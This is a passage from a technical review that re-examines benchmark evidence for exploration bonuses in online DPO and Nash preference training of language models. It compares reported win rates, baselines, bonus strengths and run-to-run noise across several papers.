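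Repeated runs are mostly missing too. Xie and colleagues trained each model once. The SELM results are averages of three runs, but the paper mentions the repeats only for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The stated reason is the benchmark's high variance, so the runs may be repeated gradings of one model rather than three trained models. The language-model results for VPO and COPO are single scores with no measure of spread.

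### Scores with and without the bonus

XPO's results are the easiest to interpret because the baseline matches. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 |
| DPO, round one | 23.27 | 19.2 |
| DPO, round two | 23.68 | 20.1 |
| DPO, round three | 27.33 | 24.9 |
| XPO, round one | 22.14 | 18.7 |
| XPO, round two | 24.65 | 23.2 |
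| XPO, round three | 29.35 | 27.2 |

XPO started slightly behind DPO and finished 2.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard. These leads are smaller than the difference that changing the seed can produce.

The results on academic benchmarks are more mixed than the paper's main table shows. There, XPO's final model beats DPO's on all five academic tests, most clearly on GSM8K's grade-school math problems (76.0 against 72.9 percent). On four more tests in the appendix, plain DPO scores higher every time, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Averaged over all nine, XPO scores 59.61 and DPO 59.47. Two of XPO's four appendix scores equal the starting model's to the second decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

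The GSM8K difference arose because plain DPO lost nearly five points after round one while XPO lost less than one. Xie and colleagues point to plain DPO's drop as a weakness of training without exploration. The difference could be a real benefit of the bonus, but with nine tests and one run of each method, one difference of this size would not be very surprising by chance.

The next table gives each method's lead over plain DPO after every round, again in points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A negative number means plain DPO scored higher.

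| Method and model | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |

Five of the six final leads are positive, but they are not all independent evidence for the bonus. The three Zephyr rows share one set of DPO scores, and the two Llama-3-8B-Instruct rows share another. If the Zephyr baseline happened to be a poor run, SELM, VPO and COPO would all look better than they are.

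The three comparisons with a matched baseline give final leads of 1.5 to 2.1 points, with an average of 1.9. If each lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is typical when comparing single runs, the average has a standard error of about 1.4. This is weak evidence for a gain and is quite compatible with no gain. SELM's error would be smaller if its scores are in fact averages over three separately trained models.

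Part of SELM's final lead comes from a weak third round of plain DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO reached 33.9 in round two and then slipped to 33.2, while SELM finished at 34.7. Comparing each method's best checkpoint reduces the lead from 1.5 points to 0.8. On Zephyr, DPO's score barely changed between rounds two and three, so the choice of checkpoint makes almost no difference.

On the other measures, SELM was mostly ahead, but by small margins. Its final models led by 0.15 and 0.07 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, and by 0.5 and 0.2 points on the average of six academic tests. Its answers were about as long as the baseline's, so length does not explain the gain.

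### What a lead after round one can mean

In round one, every method trains on answers that the same kind of starting model wrote before the bonus had any influence. The bonus can change which answers the oracle labels only from round two onward. A higher score at the end of round one may reflect a useful change to the loss, but it can't come from labels on new answers that the bonus helped find.

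COPO's lead on Zephyr was largest after round one, at 5.9 points, and shrank to 4.7 over the later rounds, when exploration could have improved the data. Bai and colleagues attribute COPO's results to better coverage of possible answers, but coverage cannot explain a lead that existed before the model collected any new answers. Either the count-based term helps directly as part of the loss, or the new runs differed from the copied baseline in some other way. Answer length is an unlikely explanation, because COPO still led by 5.1 points in round two, when its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

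COPO's test of different bonus strengths makes it more plausible that the setups differed. Bai and colleagues ran the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and never set $\alpha$ to zero, so the run with the weakest bonus is the closest to a baseline from their own code.

| Run | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, as in the SELM paper | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| COPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 32.89 | 33.18 | 33.76 |
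| COPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ (main results) | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 |
| COPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 33.70 | 34.61 | 34.82 |

After round one, the run with the weakest bonus already scores 2.0 points above the DPO figure. Making the bonus ten times stronger adds 0.8 points, and making it fifty times stronger adds no more than that. The effect could level off very early, but a simpler reading is that the new code or the new evaluation raised scores by about two points in that round even without a bonus. COPO's final lead on this model falls from 2.4 points to 1.8 when measured against the weakest bonus, and that lead comes from the best of three settings.

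COPO's headline gain is also slightly too large because it compares different rounds. Bai and colleagues report an increase from 22.19 to 27.21 on Zephyr, but the first score is from DPO's third round and the second is from COPO's second. COPO scores 26.91 in its third round, which reduces the gain from 5.0 points to 4.7. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO's final lead is 2.4 points when the win rate is corrected for length and 0.8 when it isn't, even though the two models' answers have the same average length.

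VPO's headline result also comes from an early round. Cen and colleagues report its length-controlled win rate of 22.53 after round one as the highest, ahead of the 22.19 that DPO reached after round three. VPO then fell to 21.84 and finished at 22.15, about level with DPO. Its two-point lead after round one had therefore disappeared once all the data was used, though its MT-Bench score was still 0.15 above DPO's.

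The second-round row for VPO may contain an error. Its two AlpacaEval 2 figures, 21.84 with the length correction and 18.78 without it, exactly match SELM's second-round figures on the same model. The average answer lengths are 1,663 and 1,665 characters. Two separately trained models could agree this closely by chance, but more likely part of a row was copied by mistake.

VPO and SELM add nearly the same term to the loss, so their first rounds on Zephyr are close to two groups running the same experiment. SELM scored 20.5 and VPO 22.5. The difference might come from VPO's use of rejected answers for the bonus, but it might equally come from ordinary variation between runs and setups. If variation explains the difference, that variation is as large as the gains in the matched comparisons.

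XPO trailed slightly at first and then led by a growing margin, as one would expect from exploration. The training loss in the third round contained no bonus, so the difference between the two final models must have come from the first two rounds, through the answers they produced or the weights they left behind. SELM's lead also came late, in round three, after two rounds in which it made no difference. The theory predicts later gains, so these two results fit it better than those for VPO and COPO do, even though the leads are small.

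### How strong the tested bonuses were

In XPO's first round, $\alpha$ was 0.00001. At the start of training, the DPO loss has a gradient of size $\beta/2$, or 0.05, on the log-probability of each answer, raising the winner's and lowering the loser's. The bonus has a gradient of size $\alpha$, which is 5,000 times smaller. The DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns to rank a pair correctly, but it is still 100 times larger than the bonus's when the model ranks the pair correctly with 99 percent confidence.

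Even a small bonus can have a cumulative effect because it always pushes in the same direction, while DPO's pushes on the winner and the loser partly cancel for anything the two answers have in common. The code may also scale the two terms differently from the formula. But if the code follows the formula, so weak a term seems unlikely to change what the model explores, and chance becomes a more plausible explanation for the two-point lead.

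SELM raises a similar doubt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$ for Zephyr and $\alpha = 0.0001$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their test on Zephyr, $\alpha = 0.0001$ gave nearly the same results as plain DPO, yet the 1.5-point lead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes from a run with that same value. Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be more sensitive to the bonus, but the paper has no comparable test on that model.

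A stronger bonus did not reliably improve results. On Zephyr, raising $\alpha$ shifted second-round answers toward higher PairRM scores, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that large values were less effective on AlpacaEval 2. PairRM also supplied the training labels, so higher PairRM scores are weak evidence of better answers.

### VPO's tests with its own baselines

In two other online tests, Cen and colleagues trained the baseline themselves. One used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts that the model must summarize. They trained PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 in the experiment, and used the larger PaLM 2-XS to label its summaries. VPO computed its bonus on summaries from a buffer of earlier labelled pairs. The baseline was online DPO without a bonus.

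Both methods improved steadily against the starting model, but VPO's win rate fluctuated more, especially with the stronger of the two bonuses. Later in training, VPO moved ahead, and the stronger bonus also did better in direct comparisons with online DPO. Cen and colleagues suggest that exploration slows learning at first because the data are more varied, then helps once the model has covered more possible answers. The late improvement fits that account. But the win rates fluctuate so much that the size of the lead depends on where training stops, and more seeds would be needed to distinguish the lead from the fluctuations.

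The other test was a simulation with no language model. In its simplest version, a learner chose among ten options with random rewards between 0 and 1, and beta was 1. Over 50 repeats, VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ had slightly higher regret than the version without a bonus during the first 100 rounds and lower regret in the long run. This result favors optimism more than the later simulations by Wu and colleagues, where greedy sampling did about as well as optimism.

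The gain in this simulation cannot come from finding rare options, because no option was rare. The reference model's probabilities came from random scores between 0 and 1, so even the least likely option had a probability of at least 4 percent. With ten answers per round, plain sampling would usually try every option within a few dozen rounds. The learner took only 20 small optimization steps per round, so the bonus may have changed how well the learner solved the optimization problem rather than which options it discovered. Either way, the simulation provides little evidence about answers that a language model almost never writes.

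### The share of the gain that needs no bonus

XPO's matched scores also allow an estimate of how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Between the starting model and the end of round three, XPO gained 20.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and plain DPO gained 18.25. The share that needed no bonus is therefore

$$\frac{27.33 - 9.08}{29.35 - 9.08} = \frac{18.25}{20.27} \approx 90 \text{ percent}$$

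On Arena-Hard the same calculation gives 87 percent. Measured from the end of DPO's first round, the share is much lower:

$$\frac{27.33 - 23.27}{29.35 - 23.27} = \frac{4.06}{6.08} \approx 67 \text{ percent}$$

The corresponding figure for Arena-Hard is 71 percent. XPO's lead is about two points in both calculations, but the total gain it is divided by falls from about 20 points to 6.

Round one uses only answers collected from the starting model before the first update, so it is essentially offline training on the model's own answers. It produced 14 of plain DPO's 18 points. The starting model is the right baseline for measuring what a bonus adds to preference training as a whole, but the end of round one is better for measuring what it adds to online training in particular, because that leaves out the large improvement from a single batch of labels.

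Even the second measure does not isolate online training, because each later round also added about 20,000 new prompts. Some of the four points that DPO gained after round one may come from the extra prompts and labels rather than from answers by a newer model. Xie and colleagues did not train a control to separate the two, which could have been trained offline on all 60,000 prompts with every answer from the starting model. If that control scored 25.3 on AlpacaEval 2, online training would account for 2.0 points without the bonus and 4.0 with it, and the share of the gain that needs no bonus would fall to half.

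The same calculations give widely different results for the other methods. All figures use AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, and Zephyr's starting point is the model before the preparatory round of DPO.

| Method and model | Share without a bonus, from the starting model | Share without a bonus, from DPO's round one |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | 90 percent | 67 percent |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 87 percent | 45 percent |
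| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87 percent | 60 percent |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 100 percent | 102 percent |
| COPO, Zephyr-7B | 75 percent | 26 percent |
| COPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81 percent | 49 percent |

The problems with the copied baseline also affect the VPO and COPO rows. In particular, COPO's 26 percent is based on attributing the whole lead to the bonus, including the 5.9 points that appeared in round one.

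The shares measured from the starting model are also much less sensitive to noise. If XPO's true lead were zero, both shares would be 100 percent. If it were five points, the share measured from the starting model would fall to 78 percent and the share measured from round one to 45 percent. These experiments therefore support the claim that most of the improvement from preference training needs no bonus, but they cannot show whether plain training captures half of the additional gain from later rounds or nearly all of it.

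### Whether XPO saved data

Xie and colleagues also claim that XPO matches methods with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data. They base this on a comparison with the final model of Dong and colleagues, which came from the same starting model and the same prompts. Dong and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst, while XPO's pipeline generated two. The fourfold difference in data that the paper describes is therefore in generated answers, as both methods trained on one pair per prompt.

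| Final model | Answers per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2 | 27.33 | 24.9 |
| XPO | 2 | 29.35 | 27.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | 8 | 31.7 | 23.1 |

On Arena-Hard, plain DPO with two answers per prompt scores 24.9 and the model trained with eight scores 23.1, so beating that model with fewer answers does not require the exploration bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, both two-answer models score below the eight-answer model, although XPO closes a little under half of plain DPO's gap. The nine academic tests do not support the claim either, with averages of 59.94 for the eight-answer model, 59.61 for XPO and 59.47 for plain DPO.

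The order of the models on the two chat benchmarks also suggests that generating more answers was not the only difference. If eight answers per prompt gave better training data and nothing else differed, Dong and colleagues' model should not lose to plain DPO on Arena-Hard. Its training settings may have differed in other ways, or the two benchmarks may reward different styles of answer. Xie and colleagues evaluated all the models themselves under one configuration, so differences in testing do not explain the result.

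A direct test of data saving would compare how many pairs XPO and plain DPO need to reach the same score, and the round-by-round results allow a rough comparison. XPO after two rounds, or about 40,000 pairs, scores below DPO after three rounds on both benchmarks, so it did not save a full round. If XPO's scores rose linearly between its second and third rounds, it would have matched DPO's final AlpacaEval 2 score after about 51,000 pairs and its final Arena-Hard score after about 49,000, compared with the 60,000 that DPO used. If XPO's lead is real, that would be a saving of 14 to 19 percent.

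Zhang, Yu and colleagues make a similar claim for SELM. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with Zephyr as the starting model, SELM beat iterative DPO even when DPO had trained on twice as much data. SELM did not have this advantage when both methods were scored against GPT-4's answers. It scored 20.5 after one round, below DPO's 22.1 after two, and 21.8 after two rounds, slightly below DPO's 22.2 after three. Both results may be correct, because a model can win more comparisons with one opponent without doing better against another, but the data saving depends on which opponent is used.

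The ICLR 2025 version of the XPO paper contains none of these experiments, so XPO's benchmark scores come only from the 2024 version. The abstract no longer mentions better sample efficiency in practice, and Xie and colleagues describe the paper's focus as "purely theoretical", though they still call the method highly practical. The appendices contain related work, proofs and a new guarantee for training with large batches. They give no reason for dropping the experiments, but the omission is not a retraction, since the 2024 version had already called the evaluation preliminary and left a fuller one to future work.

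## Later studies that train several exploration methods in one setup

The XPO paper's experiments were removed in revision, but four later papers retrained XPO alongside newer methods. Each used the same starting model, prompts and oracle for all the methods it compared. One of the four reproduced XPO's two-point lead on AlpacaEval 2. In another, XPO beat plain DPO with one starting model and lost to it with the other. The remaining two add little evidence, because one reports baseline scores almost identical to an earlier paper's and the other has no plain DPO run.

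### Win rates with seven loss functions

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* compares the most methods: plain DPO, SELM, XPO, VPO and three versions of GEB. Training lasted three rounds, starting from either the Llama-3-8B model used in XPO's original experiments or Mistral-Instruct-v0.3. The table gives percentage win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts, under the usual KL penalty. The training oracle also judged the responses.

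| Method | Llama-3-8B | Lead over plain DPO | Mistral | Lead over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 73.11 | | 78.42 | |
| SELM | 74.19 | +1.08 | 77.56 | −0.86 |
| XPO | 72.40 | −0.71 | 79.71 | +1.29 |
| VPO | 71.61 | −1.50 | 78.57 | +0.15 |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 74.34 | +1.23 | 81.00 | +2.58 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 74.76 | +1.65 | 80.00 | +1.58 |
| GEB, arctanh | 74.98 | +1.87 | 79.71 | +1.29 |

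None of the three older bonuses beats plain DPO by more than 1.3 points, and their order changes from one model to the other. SELM is the only one ahead of plain DPO on Llama and the only one behind it on Mistral. Averaged over the two models, SELM is 0.1 points ahead of plain DPO, XPO is 0.3 ahead, and VPO is 0.7 behind. XPO on Llama and SELM on Mistral both have a lower win rate than plain DPO but a higher average reward.

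The scores for the older bonuses (SELM, XPO and VPO) come from single runs. In the paper's repeated runs of plain DPO and GEB, the standard deviation was about one point, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The six differences, all between −1.5 and +1.3 points, are about what we would expect if these three methods and plain DPO were equally good.

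GEB's lead over plain DPO has better support. Over five repeats, its three versions led by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama. Li, Oh and Li found that five of these six leads were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, all except the $-\pi$ version on Llama. The six tests are not independent, since all three versions are compared with the same five DPO runs on each model, but luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

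Whether GEB beats the older bonuses is much less clear, because Li, Oh and Li trained with each of those only once. On Mistral, XPO's single score of 79.71 falls within the range of GEB's three five-run averages (79.60 to 80.60). On Llama, SELM's single score of 74.19 also falls within the range of GEB's averages (73.90 to 74.55).

Part of GEB's lead also seems to come from computing the bonus on rejected answers only, as the main results do. When Li, Oh and Li computed it on both answers instead, the leads on Mistral fell from 1.3–2.6 points to 1.1–1.4, an average drop of about a third. That fraction is rough because these are again single runs.

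The study could easily have measured noise between runs but didn't. It includes a "failed exploratory bonus", the uncorrected optimism term, which equals zero under the usual penalty. Training with this bonus should be identical to plain DPO, and the table lists identical scores for the two, presumably from the same run. A second run would have shown how much the scores of two equivalent methods can differ.

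### AlpacaEval 2 scores and diversity

On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and Llama as the starting model, plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 25.72. The $-\pi$ version of GEB reached 28.27, the $1/\pi$ version 26.10 and the arctanh version 24.90, below plain DPO. On average, the three versions beat plain DPO by 0.7 points. This ranking reverses the one on the held-out prompts, where arctanh came first and $-\pi$ last. At least one of the two rankings must be mostly noise or reflect its judge's preferences. Li, Oh and Li give no AlpacaEval 2 scores for SELM, XPO or VPO, so their study cannot confirm or refute the leads originally reported for those methods on that benchmark.

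All three versions scored higher than plain DPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 68.4 to 71.0 percent compared with 67.6 percent. The largest gain equals 17 more problems solved.

If the bonus works by exploration, the answers should become more varied. Li, Oh and Li measured this variety in the last round with distinct-n, the number of different $n$-word sequences in the sampled answers divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences.

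| Words per sequence | Plain DPO | GEB, $-\pi$ | GEB, $1/\pi$ | GEB, arctanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=1$ | 0.0189 | 0.0192 | 0.0191 | 0.0192 |
| $n=2$ | 0.2700 | 0.2694 | 0.2738 | 0.2730 |
| $n=3$ | 0.6349 | 0.6323 | 0.6401 | 0.6391 |
| $n=4$ | 0.8418 | 0.8420 | 0.8448 | 0.8447 |

The numbers differ by no more than 1.6 percent of the plain DPO value. The $-\pi$ version, which did best on AlpacaEval 2 and on Mistral, used slightly fewer distinct two-word and three-word sequences than plain DPO, so more varied wording can't explain its gains. Distinct-n could miss a change that matters more, such as a new way of solving a problem in familiar words. Li, Oh and Li found that GEB's answers were less probable under the reference model, but any training that moves a model further from its reference has that effect, whether or not the answers contain new ideas.

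### XPO and SE-POPO against plain DPO

Chen and colleagues compared plain DPO, XPO and their own SE-POPO, again starting from Llama-3-8B. In their code, the methods differed only in the loss. All three drew both answers from the current model and replaced the reference model after every round. Plain DPO therefore had the same changing opponent that is central to SE-POPO's theory, so that opponent cannot explain any lead SE-POPO had over plain DPO.

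The first two result columns below give the win rate over the starting model, as judged by the training oracle. The next two use a different judge. Length is the average number of characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method, round three | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
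| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

XPO leads plain DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, almost exactly its lead in the original paper. This is the clearest case of another group reproducing an earlier gain. However, Chen and colleagues chose the bonus strengths for XPO and SE-POPO by their results on AlpacaEval, which weakens this evidence. That choice also favours SE-POPO, but its lead of 4.0 points is larger than tuning alone would usually produce.

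Chen and colleagues put little weight on AlpacaEval 2. They argue that in practice the same people supply the training labels and judge the final model, so a test with a different judge offers little insight. On the two measures they prefer, SE-POPO leads plain DPO by 1.0 and 1.1 points, and XPO leads it by 0.6 and 0.5. They report one run of each method and no measure of spread.

Length could account for some of this, since the training oracle's win rates are not corrected for it. At the end of round two, SE-POPO's answers were 13 percent longer than plain DPO's, and XPO's were 8 percent longer. SE-POPO also led by 1.9 points on the AlpacaEval prompts after round one, before the bonus had influenced which answers the oracle labelled, and that lead had shrunk to 1.1 points by the end.

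In the 2024 experiments, plain DPO's GSM8K score dropped late and ended 3.1 points behind XPO's. This drop did not recur in the runs by Chen and colleagues, where plain DPO gained about a point after round one and finished 0.7 points behind. Averaged over nine academic tests, the three methods are practically equal, at 59.0 for plain DPO, 59.1 for XPO and 59.0 for SE-POPO.

### DEPO and its baselines

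The next paper builds directly on SE-POPO. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose DEPO, which estimates how well past labels cover each comparison. A frozen language model turns every answer into a list of 512 numbers, and $\psi$ is the difference between the lists for the two answers in a pair. The uncertainty of a pair is

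$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over all pairs labelled so far, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $\gamma$ sets the scale. If past pairs differed in the same direction as the new one, $V$ is large in that direction and $b$ is small. DEPO adds $b$ inside SE-POPO's bonus, which becomes $\alpha\,\sigma(-h(x,y') + b)$, with $y'$ the sampler's answer. (The paper prints $h$ with the opposite sign in its practical objective, but the derivation leads to this one.)

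The uncertainty has very little influence on this loss. Training cannot change $b$, which depends only on the collected data and a frozen model, so $b$ affects the gradient only by shifting where the algorithm evaluates the slope of $\sigma$. Zhang, Tang and colleagues scale $b$ to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the slope by at most 2 percent. For answers that training has already made less likely, a larger $b$ even weakens the gradient. If the code follows the formula, DEPO is SE-POPO with a very small adjustment.

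DEPO still leads in the reported scores. The judges are the same as in the previous table, and the paper gives a spread for each score.

| Method, round three | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 91.2 ± 0.47 | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 8.29 ± 0.34 |
| XPO | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 91.6 ± 0.35 | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 8.21 ± 0.41 |
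| SE-POPO | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 92.4 ± 0.67 | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 8.38 ± 0.38 |
| DEPO | 74.1 ± 0.53 | 92.8 ± 0.39 | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 8.45 ± 0.36 |

The rows for the three older methods nearly match the results of Chen and colleagues. None of the nine win rates differs by more than 0.2 points, and the average difference is under 0.1, although the stated spreads run from 0.35 to 0.71. Fresh training runs would almost certainly have differed more. The paper's test of sampling rules also includes two average rewards, −4.09 and −2.63, that Chen and colleagues had reported for plain DPO. Whatever the explanation, these rows should not count as a second confirmation that XPO and SE-POPO beat plain DPO.

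If the older rows do come from the earlier runs, the difference in beta is also a problem. Chen and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, while DEPO's main results use 0.03. At 0.1, DEPO scores slightly below SE-POPO in win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts (92.3 against 92.4) and slightly below plain DPO on GSM8K (77.28 against 77.38). DEPO's small lead over SE-POPO could then come from the change in beta.

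DEPO's results also depend heavily on the bonus strength. With a tenth of the chosen strength, it scores 72.2 on the held-out prompts and 90.2 on the AlpacaEval prompts. With twice the chosen strength, it scores 72.4 and 89.6. All four scores are below plain DPO's. A very weak bonus should give roughly the same result as plain DPO, but the weaker setting scores a full point lower on the AlpacaEval prompts, which suggests that the DEPO runs and the baseline used slightly different setups. There is no run with the strength at zero to check this.

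Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO's labelled pairs spread over more directions in the 512-dimensional space than plain DPO's, but their figures contradict each other and can't be used as evidence that DEPO explores more. They give an effective dimension of 81 percent of the maximum for DEPO and 73 percent for plain DPO. They also report that ten directions hold 69 percent of the total variation for plain DPO. By the paper's definition, this limits plain DPO's effective dimension to $10/0.69^2$, or about 21, which is 4 percent of 512. DEPO's two figures conflict in the same way.

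The earlier paper has no comparable coding results. The coding experiments started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and in each comparison the program that passed more tests counted as the preferred response. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and the table gives the percentage that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
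| Plain DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

XPO and SE-POPO have a small but consistent lead over plain DPO, at 0.5 to 0.8 points on every level. DEPO leads plain DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium and 1.0 on the hardest. Its loss differs little from SE-POPO's, so the four-point gap between the two on easy and medium problems is hard to attribute to the uncertainty estimate. A difference in tuning or in beta seems more likely.

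### DENPO and plain Nash training

DPO assumes that every answer has a reward, which rules out circular preferences. A group of people can easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash training drops the assumption and looks for a model that no rival can beat more than half the time, after both pay the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The baseline in the most recent of the four papers is iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which approaches this goal in rounds. Its target after round $t$ is

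$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\eta\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\eta\beta}\; e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats an answer from the current model. Answers that usually win gain probability, and the step size $\eta$ determines how much. INPO fits this target with a squared-error loss on pairs of the current model's own answers. It has no exploration bonus, so it is the Nash counterpart of plain online DPO.

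Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO can stall for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$, much as online DPO can. Their practical method, DENPO, adds two parts, one of which is a loss term that keeps each new model close to the last one by raising the probability of the model's own recent answers. They call this term pessimistic and describe it as a stabilizer, whereas XPO's bonus works in the opposite direction.

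The other part is a second model, the explorer, which writes one answer of each pair. In the theoretical version, the explorer looks for answers on which the labels so far leave the most room for disagreement. That search is too expensive for a language model, so DENPO trains the explorer to favour answers whose probability rose in the latest update. The ideal solution of this simpler objective is

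$$\hat{\pi}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/b}$$

with $b$ the strength of a penalty. At $b = 1$ the explorer is simply the current model. Below 1, it goes further in the direction of the last update. Nothing in the formula depends on which answers the oracle has already compared, so the explorer runs ahead of the model more than it searches for neglected answers.

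The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, with three training runs per setting. Nan and colleagues tried four step sizes for each method and lowered beta at the two largest. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-controlled results, with the judge in brackets.

| Step size | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o mini) | DENPO, same | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo) | DENPO, same | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, same |
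|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.69 | 52.03 | 45.81 | 44.29 | 50.83 | 50.70 |
| 2 times | 52.09 | 52.56 | 44.15 | 45.54 | 48.57 | 53.07 |
| 4 times | 46.25 | 57.57 | 39.61 | 47.48 | 38.70 | 51.43 |
| 8 times | 30.24 | 58.33 | 26.77 | 47.93 | 17.67 | 55.10 |

DENPO's main gains over INPO are 4.64, 2.12 and 4.27 points, with DENPO at its largest step and INPO at the default, which was its best setting on all three measures. With three runs each, the gains are about 7.5, 2.3 and 2.6 times their standard errors, so the first is very unlikely to be due to chance and the other two are suggestive. Judging the same trained models with GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini cuts the AlpacaEval 2 gain by more than half. INPO did best at the smallest step tested and DENPO at the largest, so either might improve outside that range.

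Most of DENPO's gain over INPO seems to come from more stable training. At the default step size, where INPO trains without trouble, DENPO scores slightly lower on all three measures. If the explorer were finding valuable answers, DENPO should show some benefit at that setting too. DENPO pulls ahead as the step size grows and INPO deteriorates, until at eight times the default INPO is worse than the starting model. A term that ties each model to its predecessor should prevent this kind of collapse, with or without an explorer.

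Exploration may still contribute, since only a model that can take large steps can make full use of what an explorer finds. DENPO trailed INPO on AlpacaEval 2 after round one and overtook it in round two. Exploration would produce this timing, but so would better stability over several rounds. Running INPO with only the stabilizing term and with only the explorer would separate the two effects, but Nan and colleagues report neither.

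The methods also differ in data selection and compute. INPO generates eight answers per prompt and keeps the 70 percent of pairs with the widest reward margins, while DENPO uses every prompt and trains two models per round, which takes about twice the compute. To account for the extra compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds. Its scores fell in the later rounds, and DENPO beat its best checkpoint by 3.8, 1.2 and 2.2 points.

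The study did not run plain DPO. XPO is its only DPO-type method, and it scored 47.06, 40.75 and 45.33, five to seven points below INPO at the default step. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one took half of XPO's candidate answers from the reference model, which loosely follows XPO's theory. XPO's low scores might come from these weaker answers, from its bonus or from the DPO loss itself, and only a plain DPO run could separate these causes. Without that run, DENPO's gain over plain iterative DPO is also unknown.

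### The value of a shared setup

All four groups rank their own method first on most measures. They had a strong incentive to improve that method and little incentive to tune plain DPO or INPO. Comparisons between two older methods are more trustworthy because neither method is the group's own. But even these aren't neutral, since a group that proposes a new bonus benefits if exploration appears to help and the older bonuses appear to help only a little. Chen and colleagues report roughly this pattern.

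Sharing the code still removes a large source of error. After round one, before exploration could have changed the data, COPO led by 5.9 points over a baseline that apparently came from another paper. In the shared code of Chen and colleagues, XPO's lead at that stage was 0.2 points on the held-out prompts and 0.1 on the AlpacaEval prompts, as expected from two nearly identical training runs.

Training methods in a shared setup does not guarantee a strong baseline. Plain DPO from essentially the same Llama-3-8B starting model scored 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 in XPO's original experiments, 25.7 in the GEB study and 36.1 in the runs by Chen and colleagues. The three studies used different oracles, different rules for updating the reference model and perhaps different versions of the judge. Their plain DPO scores span about ten points, more than twice the largest lead that any bonus had over plain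 DPO in those studies. GEB's best model, at 28.3, is nearly eight points below the plain DPO model of Chen and colleagues. Grading differences may explain some of that gap, but a bonus that adds two points to a weak recipe may add nothing to a better one.

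## Comparisons at equal numbers of preference labels

Unlike an exploration bonus, active selection changes which pairs the oracle labels and aims to reach the same quality with fewer labels. SEA (2024) and AERO (2026), which choose pairs with an ensemble of reward models, scored higher than plain online DPO and used fewer labels. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that picks almost the opposite kind of pair from SEA and AERO, and found that random selection usually did at least as well on recent models.

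### Four things a budget can count

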